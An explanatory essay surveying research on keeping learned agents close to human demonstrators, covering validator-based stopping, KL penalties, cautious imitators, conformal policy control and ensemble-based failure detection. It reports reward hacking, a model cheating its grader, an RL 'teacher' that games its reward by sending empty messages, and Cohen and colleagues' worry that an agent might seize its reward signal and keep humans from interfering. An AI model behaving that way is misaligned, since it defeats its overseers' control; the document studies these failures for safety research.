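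The designers check the validators on the demonstrator's trajectories in the new environment, although the agent will produce its own. This works because the agent's trajectories match the demonstrator's until the agent first does something the demonstrator would not do.

### How strong is the guarantee?

Goel and colleagues proved that, with N candidate policies and n trajectories from each environment, the stopping rate in training and the extra cost in the new environment both shrink in proportion to √(log N / n). The extra cost is measured as a fraction of the largest possible cost of a task. The lower bound for PQ learning shows that no method can improve on this rate in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

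If a catastrophe has a loss of 1 and every other outcome has a loss of 0, the limit on extra loss is a limit on the extra probability of catastrophe per task. With a million candidate policies, the theorem requires about 190,000 demonstrations and 1.9 million unlabelled trajectories to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that this probability is at most 5 percent and that the agent stops in at most 5 percent of training tasks. Lowering the limit on extra catastrophe probability to one in 10,000 raises the number of unlabelled trajectories required to nearly 500 billion.

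A million policies is also very few. For a tiny neural network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, all these figures would be about 800 times higher, because the network can represent far more policies. The figures are for the worst case, like the bounds for Cohen and colleagues' imitator, and the experiments below used only 30 demonstrations.

### When the demonstrator's choices are partly random

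If the representative sometimes offers a call and sometimes sends a price list, two policies can differ slightly at every step without ever contradicting each other. SeqRejectron then keeps a running total of how far each validator has diverged from the running policy. If the running policy gives action a the probability p(a) and the validator gives it q(a), the step adds

1 − Σ √(p(a) q(a)),

which is the squared Hellinger distance. It is 0 if the policies agree exactly and 1 if they have no action in common. The agent stops when the total for any validator exceeds a budget, θ.

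Suppose that θ is 0.1 and the only alternative to a call is a price list. If the running policy gives a call a probability of 70 percent and the validator gives it 60 percent, each step adds about 0.0055, so the agent stops at the nineteenth such email. The budget runs out much faster if the validator gives a discount some probability and the running policy gives it none. If the validator gives a call, a price list and a discount probabilities of 60, 10 and 30 percent, and the running policy gives them 90, 10 and 0 percent, one step adds 0.165 and the agent stops at once.

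The budget, θ, limits how much the agent's behaviour can differ from the demonstrator's before it stops. The theorem bounds the difference in the probability of any event up to that point by √(2θ), plus a term for validators that stop too late. When θ is 0.1, √(2θ) is about 45 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point requires a θ of 0.00005, which is so small that the agent would stop after a single step on which one policy gives an action a 70 percent probability and the other gives it 69. Such a small budget is practical only if the designers have so many demonstrations that all the remaining policies are almost identical.

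Under the guarantee, halving the limits on stopping and on extra cost can take 16 times as many demonstrations if the demonstrator acts randomly, compared with four times as many if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Goel and colleagues found a guarantee in which the number grows more slowly when the demonstrator takes over after the agent stops and the demonstrator's random choices make little difference to the final cost. They also proved that any learner that runs a policy from its own list needs, in the worst case, at least eight times as many demonstrations to halve both limits. No efficient way to run the exact algorithm is known for random demonstrators.

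### When the human is not on the list

A rule that discards a policy after one mismatch with the demonstrator could discard every candidate if none matches exactly. For demonstrators who always do the same thing in the same situation, Goel and colleagues penalize mismatches instead, so a policy with a few mismatches can still serve as a validator.

Let Δ be the chance that the best available policy departs from the demonstrator at some point in a task, in whichever of the two environments this is more likely. The theorem's limits on stopping and extra cost include a term proportional to √Δ, which remains however much data there is. If the best policy departs in one task in 100, the theorem limits stopping in training to about 61 percent of tasks and extra cost to about 58 percent of the maximum, even with unlimited data. If it departs in one task in 10,000, both limits are about 5.7 percent.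 Goldwasser and colleagues had already found that such a square-root term is unavoidable for single decisions.

The same method allows for a different demonstrator in each environment, such as a test driver in one and thousands of strangers with dashcams in the other. It works if a single policy on the list resembles the first demonstrator in the old environment and the second in the new one, which is plausible if the two demonstrators face different situations. But if the representative now refuses requests that they used to grant, no policy that depends only on the request can match both, and Δ is large.

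### Five simulated tests

Goel and colleagues tested a practical version of SeqRejectron in five simulated environments. The demonstrator in each was a program trained by reinforcement learning in both the old and new conditions, so it did well in both. The imitator learned from 30 demonstrations in the old conditions.

Because they could not list every policy that fits the demonstrations, they trained many networks, kept the most accurate ones, and chose committees of three validators from these. To set θ, they ran 100 fresh episodes in the old conditions and took the smallest value at which the agent stopped in at most 5 percent of them. They used no data from the new conditions to set θ.

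When the agent stopped, the demonstrator took over for the rest of the episode. Each result is an average over eight runs, and each run had 100 episodes in the old conditions and 100 in the new ones. The gap is the difference in score between the demonstrator and an imitator that never stops, both measured in the new conditions.

| Environment | What changed | Share of the gap closed | Training episodes stopped |
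|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (swinging a weight upright) | Weight 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber (Atari game) | Harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway (Atari game) | Harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders (Atari game) | Harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker (two-legged robot) | Motors at 40% of their normal torque | 51% | 1.6% |

The agent therefore learned to tell the new conditions from the old ones well enough to hand over in time, at least in the first three. But the share of the gap closed includes the demonstrator's performance after the handover, so an agent that handed over at the first step of every new episode would close the whole gap. In Pendulum, a single well-chosen validator disagreed with the imitator at some point in 96 percent of the new episodes, so much of the near-perfect score probably came from the demonstrator's actions.

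Choosing validators carefully mattered less than the theory might suggest. Goel and colleagues compared SeqRejectron with a committee drawn at random from the same networks, and with a rule that uses all the networks and stops when enough of them disagree with the imitator. In Pendulum, with stops in 5 percent of training episodes, SeqRejectron left 0.2 percent of the gap and the random committee left 27 percent. In the other four environments, both simpler methods matched SeqRejectron to within the noise.

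How the networks were trained mattered more. In BipedalWalker, validators trained in the same way as the imitator closed only 16 percent of the gap. When Goel and colleagues also trained validators to disagree with the imitator on the unlabelled trajectories, the validators closed 51 percent, the figure in the table. In an easier version of Freeway, where the demonstrator took the same action in every training situation, validators without this extra training never disagreed, so the agent never stopped. These results support Hubinger's objection that networks trained in the same way may share a flaw, and suggest that training validators to disagree is a partial remedy.

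That remedy can produce validators that don't meet the theorem's conditions. In six of the eight Space Invaders runs, none of the 25 validators trained to disagree fitted the demonstrations closely enough to do so, but Goel and colleagues used them anyway.

The running total also worked well in Space Invaders. With stops in 5 percent of training episodes, the Hellinger rule closed 68 percent of the gap, compared with 4 percent for a rule that counted how often the validators' most likely actions differed.

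The method helped much less when the change was mild. It closed only 11 to 14 percent of the gap when the walking robot's motors ran at 60 percent of normal torque or when there was wind. It closed none of the gap when the only change was a single shove at the start of the episode, because the agent detects danger by comparing situations with its demonstrations, and the situations after the shove looked like those in training.

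### What the method needs from the new environment

SeqRejectron requires recordings of the demonstrator at work in the new environment, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these may not exist before deployment. For example, preparing a self-driving car for blizzards requires recordings of someone driving through them. Rare dangers are even harder to prepare for. If impostors appear in one conversation in 10,000, a batch of 1,000 conversations has a 90 percent chance of containing none, and the designers would then have no reason from the batch to choose a validator that flags impostors. The agent might still stop when an impostor wrote to it, but the guarantee would not ensure that it did.

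There is also no fixed limit on how often the agent stops in the new environment. As in PQ learning, the stopping rate there can exceed the training limit by up to the total variation distance. For SeqRejectron, this is the distance between whole trajectories, which tends to grow with task length. If each email has an independent 1 percent chance of being a kind the agent has never seen, the agent might stop in most conversations of 100 emails. Goel and colleagues note that a large shift can make it stop in nearly every episode.

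The handoff results assume that the demonstrator can take over at any moment without penalty. In one version of Space Invaders, where the demonstrator always took its most likely action, late handoffs led to lower scores than letting the imitator continue alone.

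## Can a cautious imitator restrain an agent that seeks reward?

Even a perfect imitator of the sales representative will never write better emails than the representative. Developers who want better performance often train a model to imitate people first, then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned a high reward. A sales agent might earn a reward for every client who signs a contract.

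The reward may differ from what the developers want. If a second model assigns the reward by predicting how people would rate each email, the agent may find emails that score well only because the prediction is wrong. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models that learned from flawed rewards in simple grid worlds. The reward they could observe rose while a hidden measure of safety stagnated or fell. The pattern was the same with larger models and different prompts.

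### The price of moving away from the imitator

The usual countermeasure is to keep the agent close to the imitator it started as. Developers measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, π₀(a) is the probability that the imitator takes it, and the sum covers all actions. The unit is the nat. If the imitator offers a call 70 percent of the time and a price list 30 percent, an agent that offers them 90 and 10 percent of the time has moved 0.12 nats away. An agent that always does what the imitator would do once in 22,000 times has moved 10 nats, and an agent that ever does something the imitator never would has moved infinitely far.

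During training the agent then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the second term, the agent may exploit errors in the reward model. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from the imitator's policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the best policy under this objective as the imitator's policy tilted towards high reward. To compute it, one multiplies the imitator's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to one.

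Reward can tilt the best policy far from the imitator. Suppose the imitator would write a certain misleading email once in a billion times, and this email earns one point more than every other email, all of which earn the same. If β is 1, the best policy writes it about 2.7 times in a billion. If β is 0.04, the best policy writes it almost 99 percent of the time. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as an example of the values common when the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer. Real training may never reach that policy, because the agent has to write the email by chance before it can learn to repeat it.

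A stronger KL penalty can also limit what an agent learns. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that had discovered how to cheat its grader did so 49.8 percent of the time in one setting. Strengthening the penalty suppressed the cheating, but largely by preventing the model from learning, since its accuracy stayed within three points of where it began. *CARE-RFT* (2026) found that the penalty preserved calibration and factual accuracy but limited gains in reasoning. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested an alternative that steers training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate, and it did better than a KL penalty in a range of tests.

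Developers can set a fixed budget of nats instead of penalizing each nat. The table shows the highest probability of disaster that each budget allows if the imitator perfectly copies a human who would cause the disaster in one task in a billion.

| Budget for the whole task | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 6% |
| 10 nats | 52% |
| 20 nats | 97% |

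A KL limit therefore rules out events that have zero probability under the imitator, but it keeps rare events rare only if the KL budget is very small. These figures also assume that the imitator copies the human perfectly, which no developer has achieved.

### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Cohen and colleagues examined imperfect imitators in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose the representative never sends a contract to a stranger, but the imitator cannot rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.5 percent. The imitator is excellent by the usual measure, because the representative's divergence from it is only 0.005 nats. If the agent also sends the contract 0.5 percent of the time, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the representative is infinite.

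Training keeps the representative close to the imitator, and the penalty keeps the agent close to the imitator, but neither keeps the agent close to the representative. If sending contracts to strangers earns a high reward, the agent can do it every time for a penalty of 5.3 nats.

An ordinary Bayesian imitator inevitably leaves such openings. It averages the predictions of all its models, weighted by how plausible each one is. In a new situation, the demonstrations don't determine which model is right, so the imitator has to give some probability to actions the human would never take. This does little harm when the imitator acts alone, because it rarely takes those actions, but a reward-seeking agent can search for the ones that earn reward.

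### Waiting for something new

Cohen and colleagues proved that an opening appears whenever something simple happens for the first time. Their imitator is an ideal one (known as Solomonoff induction), whose list of models contains every computer program that predicts actions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. Take any event that has never happened before, such as the first email in Icelandic. The proof goes as follows:

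1. For every model on the list, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and from then on predicts the actions of an agent that maximises reward.
2. The variant's program is longer by Δ bits, which describe the event, the reward and how to search for a good plan. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until the event happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio between them.
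4. When the event happens, the variants together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's total weight. An agent that now starts to maximise reward moves at most Δ × ln 2 nats away from the imitator, over the whole rest of its life.

If Δ is 100 bits, the agent has a budget of 69 nats for pursuing reward without restraint. Spread over a million emails, that is less than 0.0001 nats per email. The agent can also save its budget by imitating the human until the event arrives. The bound does not depend on how careful the human is.

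The variants behave like the deceptive models in the debate about Cohen's earlier imitator, which predict the human perfectly until a chosen moment. The worry in that debate was that such models might dominate the imitator's predictions, but a weight of one in a billion is enough here, because a reward-seeker can act as a variant predicts while diverging from the imitator by only 21 nats.

More demonstrations help very little. Some simple events occur in them and are no longer new, so the next new event takes longer to describe and Δ rises. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, even the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof treats each step number as an event. Some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions,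 so there is always a simple event that has not happened yet.

The theorem shows that a reward-maximising policy fits within the budget, but it doesn't show that training would find that policy. No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Part of Δ depends on the probability the imitator assigned to the entire history so far, and Cohen and colleagues admit this part is harder to interpret. The result is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be, since an agent might secure the highest reward permanently by taking control of the reward signal and keeping humans from interfering.

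Other measures of closeness can be worse. If the developers limit the total variation distance to 0.01, the agent can move one percentage point of probability onto whatever plan earns the most reward, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of a human who would never follow that plan. Cohen and colleagues proved that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely.

### The teacher who said nothing

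To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art, wrote the student's lines. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the imitator that the agent was supposed to stay close to.

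They first tried the standard approach, a fixed penalty per token (a word or part of one), but had trouble finding a workable setting. A low penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a high penalty kept it from learning anything. So they designed an agent that could not exceed a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages, because the student tends to send one back and an empty reply gets a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, staying silent used very little, because Mixtral predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it still used most of its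 budget trying.

In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time. Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent sent them more often. A small divergence per token therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe, because one early divergence can change the rest of the conversation.

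The agent may have exploited the imitator's ignorance, or it may only have exploited a rare human habit. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens in one conversation in 22,000 happen every time. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. That seems right, but it is a judgement about Mixtral's training data, not based on counting examples in it.

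The result was bad teaching, which is far less serious than a catastrophe. The experiment also doesn't test one step of the argument. The theorem relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple to describe because it maximises reward, but silence is simple to describe for other reasons.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's divergence from a more cautious imitator, the one that asks for help when its models disagree. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its most plausible models gives that action, and it asks for help with whatever probability remains.

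The earlier example had two models of the representative. In model A, the representative offers a call 90 percent of the time and a price list 10 percent of the time, and never offers a discount. In model B, the figures are 60, 10 and 30 percent. Suppose A is true but the imitator considers both equally likely. The table shows the penalty an agent would incur for always taking the same action.

| Action | Divergence from the representative | From an ordinary imitator | From the cautious imitator |
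|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0.1 nats | 0.3 nats | 0.5 nats |
| Price list | 2.3 nats | 2.3 nats | 2.3 nats |
| Discount | Infinite | 1.9 nats | Infinite |

If the true model is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Lowering the probabilities in the reference policy π₀ can only increase an agent's divergence from it. So any agent that stays within a divergence budget measured from the cautious imitator also stays within that budget measured from the human.

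An ordinary imitator rules out only actions that its evidence shows the human would never take, while a cautious one also rules out actions that the human might never take. Cohen and colleagues summarise this new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

If the plausible models have no action in common, every action exceeds any finite budget, so the agent has to decline and ask. The designers can discourage needless questions by giving an unfinished task a reward of zero. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on how often the imitator asks when it acts alone, but they don't prove that limit for a reward-seeker.

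The remedy makes the limit as strong as one measured from the human, but no stronger. Such a limit fully protects only against things the human would never do. With a budget of 10 nats, the probability of a disaster could still rise from one in a billion to 52 percent, as the earlier table shows.

The idea is untested because the cautious imitator is still intractable. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse a group of separately trained networks as a substitute where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. They also expect the constraint to limit performance, and think it could allow an agent to be "decently" superhuman but not to reach the highest level.

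A later proposal, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), does not use an imitator. Its agent pursues reward directly but believes that a huge loss, −L, is possible, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. It hands control to a human mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. If L is 100 and the agent otherwise expects 0.9 per step, it hands over control when it thinks there is about a 2 percent chance of getting −100 at every step from then on.

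Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if an event is simple enough to describe, the agent will not cause it unless a mentor has already done so. The agent therefore cannot create the kind of opening that the theorem about new events relies on, but it could still cause a disaster that takes a long description. Their agent also reasons over every possible program, so no computer can run it exactly.

### Capping how much likelier an action can become

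A budget in nats doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harm, so developers have to find a workable one by trial and error. Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, lets them choose the acceptable rate of harm directly. They need a safe policy π₀, whose average loss they already accept, and a new policy π that earns more reward but may be dangerous. The method builds a compromise between the two, in which the probability of each action is proportional to

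min(π(a), c × π₀(a)),

where c is a cap. A very low cap gives back the safe policy and a very high one gives the new policy.

Suppose the safe policy offers a call 70 percent of the time, a price list 29 percent and a discount 1 percent, while the new policy offers a discount 80 percent of the time. To choose the cap, the designers look at 1,000 emails written under the safe policy. Ten offered a discount, and four of those ten were the only emails that lost money.

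| Cap (c) | Call | Price list | Discount | Estimated chance of losing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 71% | 24% | 5% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 24% |
| 80 | 15% | 5% | 80% | 37% |

The last column is a weighted average of the recorded losses. Each old email's weight is the probability of its action under the capped policy divided by the probability of that action under the safe one. With a cap of 5, for example, each discount counts 20 times. As in conformal risk control, the calculation adds one imaginary email with the largest possible loss, and here it also gets the largest weight. The designers start with the lowest cap and stop before the first one whose estimate exceeds their tolerance. If they will accept a 10 percent chance of losing money, they choose 5. Searching upwards prevents them from picking a high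 cap whose estimate is low only by luck.

The agent can use rejection sampling instead of calculating the capped probabilities. It drafts an email from the new policy and keeps the draft with probability c × π₀(a)/π(a), or always if that value is above one. Otherwise it discards the draft and tries again. With a cap of 5, it keeps every call and price list but only one discount in 16, so it writes four drafts per email on average. For low caps, drafting from the safe policy and rejecting from there is quicker.

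### What the cap guarantees

If α is the designers' tolerance and B the largest possible loss, Prinster and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here ε measures instability as the average relative change in the chosen cap when a different example is left out of the data. With α at 10 percent, B at 1 and ε at 0.02, the limit is 11.8 percent. But if a disaster has a loss of 1,000,000 and the designers want an average loss of 1, the same ε gives a limit of about 20,000. The theorem takes ε as given. It also assumes exact weights, which are too slow to compute for an agent that has changed its policy many times, so the experiments used approximations.

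The first of the three main experiments tested only the method's extension of conformal risk control, without a policy cap. GPT-3.5 answered medical questions, and a filter removed the lowest-confidence claims. For 20 targets between 0.5 and 10 percent, the average share of remaining claims that were false was at or below the target. The filter kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

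In the second, an agent chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft noise and medical care. Prinster and colleagues marked some records as off limits and set a tolerance of 20 percent. The capped agent stayed within that tolerance while its predictions improved, and in some cases it predicted better than an uncapped agent.

The third experiment used a small language model to design strings of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing proteins. Some strings were invalid, much as some proteins can't be produced in a laboratory. Over repeated rounds of training, the share of invalid strings quickly rose above 80 percent without a cap, while the cap kept it under control. Tolerances above 60 percent gave slightly better designs than no cap at all, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. That is useful for a chemist, but a safeguard against catastrophe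 needs a far lower tolerance.

The guarantee is an average over situations, so the agent could do most of its harm in one kind of email. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. The agent can compute how its own behaviour has changed, but not how clients will respond. If frequent discounts attract clients who haggle, the old emails no longer show what a discount will cost.

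### What each proposal takes for granted

For rare disasters, a cap on the ratio is much stricter than a KL budget. In the example with a cap of 5, no action becomes more than 20 times as likely as under the safe policy. If a single action causes a disaster and the safe policy takes it once in a billion emails, the capped agent takes it at most 20 times in a billion. This cap also keeps the divergence below 3 nats, but a budget of 3 nats without the cap would allow a 17 percent chance of disaster. The advantage shrinks over a long conversation because the ratios multiply, unless the cap applies to the whole conversation.

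| | KL limit with a cautious imitator | Conformal Policy Control |
|---|---|---|
| What designers need | A list of models that includes the human | A policy with acceptable average loss, and a record of its losses |
| What it limits | Divergence from the human | Average loss |
| In an unfamiliar situation | Asks if the plausible models disagree | No guarantee |
| Can developers use it now? | No | Yes |

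The safe policy could be a learned imitator, since Prinster and colleagues' theorem requires only that the safe policy's average loss is acceptable. But a cap set as a multiple of an ordinary imitator's probabilities can be too loose where the imitator doesn't know what the human would do. If the imitator gives a 0.5 percent probability to sending a stranger the contract, which the representative would never do, a policy that can multiply probabilities by 20 may do it 10 percent of the time. The calibration data would reveal the danger only if the imitator had already sent some contracts to strangers and somebody had recorded the damage.

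## Do today's learned agents know when they are unsure?

The cautious imitator, which asks for help when its models of the human disagree, is still impractical, so engineers usually use an ensemble instead, a handful of neural networks trained on the same demonstrations from different random starting weights. The networks should give similar answers where the demonstrations make clear what to do, but may differ elsewhere. Their disagreement is an indirect sign that demonstrations are scarce, as *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) explains.

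### What disagreement measures

An ensemble of networks can separate the two kinds of uncertainty that a single probability mixes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy of a prediction, which is the average of ln(1/p) over the possible actions, weighted by their probabilities p. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions leaves the epistemic part.

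Suppose two networks predict whether a client of the travel agency will want a Michelin-starred restaurant tonight.

| | First network | Second network | Average | Total uncertainty | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar client | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.64 nats | 0 |
| New client | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.64 nats | 0.32 nats |

The average prediction is the same for both clients, but only the new client gives the agent a reason to ask.

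Each network in an ensemble can predict a mean and a variance for a quantity such as a steering angle. The average of the variances estimates the demonstrator's variability, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ensembles have beaten approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, though their lead narrows once the individual networks are calibrated.

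Many current robots run a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The leading designs start from random numbers and turn them into a movement in small steps, and the network gives the direction of each step. Computing the probability of a finished movement is too slow, so Römer and colleagues compare the directions that different networks give for the same partly formed movement. They proved that, under certain conditions, a weighted sum of the squared differences between two networks' directions equals the KL divergence between their policies.

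This measure detected failures with an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. Römer and colleagues also used it to decide which tasks needed more demonstrations, which raised average success on three real-world tasks from 39 to 47 percent without increasing the total number of demonstrations. This improvement is some evidence that disagreement identifies gaps in an agent's knowledge that more data would fill.

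### SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger

Researchers have used disagreement for longer to decide who controls a robot during training. In ordinary DAgger, the robot can crash while still learning. SafeDAgger, from 2016, gave control to the demonstrator whenever the robot's action would differ from the demonstrator's by more than a set amount. To avoid asking the demonstrator at every step, it trained another network, rather than using an ensemble, to predict when this would happen.

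In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) objected that a single limit is too strict in open space and too loose beside a wall. They added a "doubt rule" that lets the robot act only if the networks' proposals vary by less than a second limit. In the original version, the robot had to pass both tests. They reasoned that skilled demonstrators keep away from danger, so an unfamiliar situation is more likely to be close to it.

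Menda and colleagues compared the two rules on a simulated pendulum. Both rules allowed the robot to act in the same share of all possible positions and speeds. The doubt rule let it act in situations near the demonstrations, while the older rule let it act in scattered situations, some of them dangerous, where it matched the demonstrator by chance. In a second simulation, of a running robot, the doubt rule produced a better imitator for the same loss of performance during training.

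Familiarity is a poor guide to safety when the job is dangerous. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks often force the demonstrator close to failure. A sales representative who sends contracts every day is in that position, because the situation is familiar but one wrong address is ruinous.

They also assumed that the demonstrator mostly does a task one way. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, networks that learn the average movement will all agree on steering straight at it. Newer policies can represent both options, but *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that their actions may vary greatly from one moment to the next, which makes failures harder to recognise.

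In a simulated driving example from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), an uncertainty estimate gave no warning of a safety violation, then triggered a request for help while the car was driving correctly. Researchers still use EnsembleDAgger as a standard baseline, as in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026).

### Why networks can agree and be wrong

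Suppose each network's prediction is the truth plus an error common to all the networks and an error of its own. The spread between the predictions reflects only the separate errors. Adding more networks gives a more precise estimate of that spread but no information about the shared error.

*Position* (2025) shows on artificial data that an ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty can stay low where the ensemble is clearly wrong. The error its members shared showed up as randomness in the data. An imitator that made this mistake would take its own ignorance for variability in the demonstrator and would have no reason to ask for help.

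In a similar case from engineering, Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms in a crash. A band of two standard deviations around their average should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time. The networks made similar predictions but shared a bias, and in one test the band contained the true value only 5 percent of the time.

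*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) gives the most detailed diagnosis. It studied three networks that predict what a simulated robot will see after it pushes a T-shaped block. In familiar conditions, their disagreement ranked the errors of one-step predictions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. Khan and Šiljak then changed the physics mid-task. The table shows the factor by which each quantity changed.

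| Change | Error in the block's predicted position | Mismatch with the next image | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor becomes slippery | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Pusher starts to grip the block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Something shoves the block | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the networks made far larger errors but agreed with one another more. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2 percent of these runs, below its 5 percent false-alarm rate in normal conditions. The shove was unpredictable, but two steps later, when the images showed the displaced block, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its usual level. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

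Khan and Šiljak traced the problem to the networks using the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes, which was the only evidence that the floor had changed. More networks of the same design would not use that evidence either. These networks predict consequences rather than human choices, but imitators could fail in the same way. If none of the networks in a sales agent's ensemble uses the sender's address, their outputs will all agree on sending the contract to the impostor.

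The mismatch with the next image did respond to all three changes, but it is available only after the robot has acted. That is soon enough when a block is sliding, but it would not prevent an agent from leaking a contract.

Disagreement also becomes less informative as situations become less familiar, which is the opposite of what a safeguard needs. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the correlation between five networks' disagreement and their errors was 0.678 when a robot acted much as it had in training, but only 0.027 when it acted at random.

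Models from different developers share errors as well. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that this happens more often with more accurate models. On questions about Colombian law, models that erred chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

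Those figures are a reason to let any one model veto an answer rather than take a majority vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so an agent that answered only when all of them agreed would be wrong on at most 1.6 percent. But it would also ask for help whenever a single weak model was wrong.

### Detecting failure instead of ignorance

Many roboticists now try to predict whether a robot will fail, without first asking what it knows. They usually measure a failure detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed attempt a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

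*SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a VLA's internal features, using both successful and failed attempts. Such a signal is needed because VLAs that succeed on 80 to 90 percent of familiar tasks succeed on only 30 to 60 percent of new ones without further training. The table compares the results of SAFE and other signals, averaged over several simulated tests.

| Signal | AUROC on familiar tasks | AUROC on new tasks |
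|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty among the probabilities the VLA gave its own outputs | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Spread of several sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance from earlier attempts in the VLA's internal features | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE (simpler version) | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The VLA's own probabilities, the obvious measure of its confidence, did little better than guessing. Only two of the policies produce these probabilities, so their row averages fewer tests. The internal features were much more informative. *SAFE* reports that the features from failing attempts at quite different tasks fall in the same region.

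SAFE uses conformal prediction to set its alarm threshold and calibrates it on successful attempts. The resulting guarantee limits how often a successful attempt triggers an alarm, but not how many failures the detector misses, which is the number that matters for safety.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposed a detector that needs no examples of failure. It uses the VLA's internal features to estimate how much of the task remains, and raises an alarm if the robot falls too far behind the average successful attempt. The paper compared it on 600 simulated attempts with SAFE and with Robometer, a large model that judges progress from video. Each detector was allowed false alarms in 5 percent of successful attempts.

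| Detector | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Average point of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 64% | 60% of the way through |
| SAFE, simpler version | 8% | 77% | 75% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, untrained on these tasks | 8% | 33% | 67% |
| Robometer, trained on these tasks | 34% | 72% | 56% |

Half of these attempts were failures, but a useful robot fails less often. Suppose it fails at 100 of 10,000 tasks. A detector that catches 72 percent of failures would stop 72 of them and miss 28, while interrupting 495 tasks that were going well. That could save a warehouse a lot of broken goods, but it cuts the failure rate by less than a factor of four, and meeting a threshold of one in a million requires a far larger reduction.

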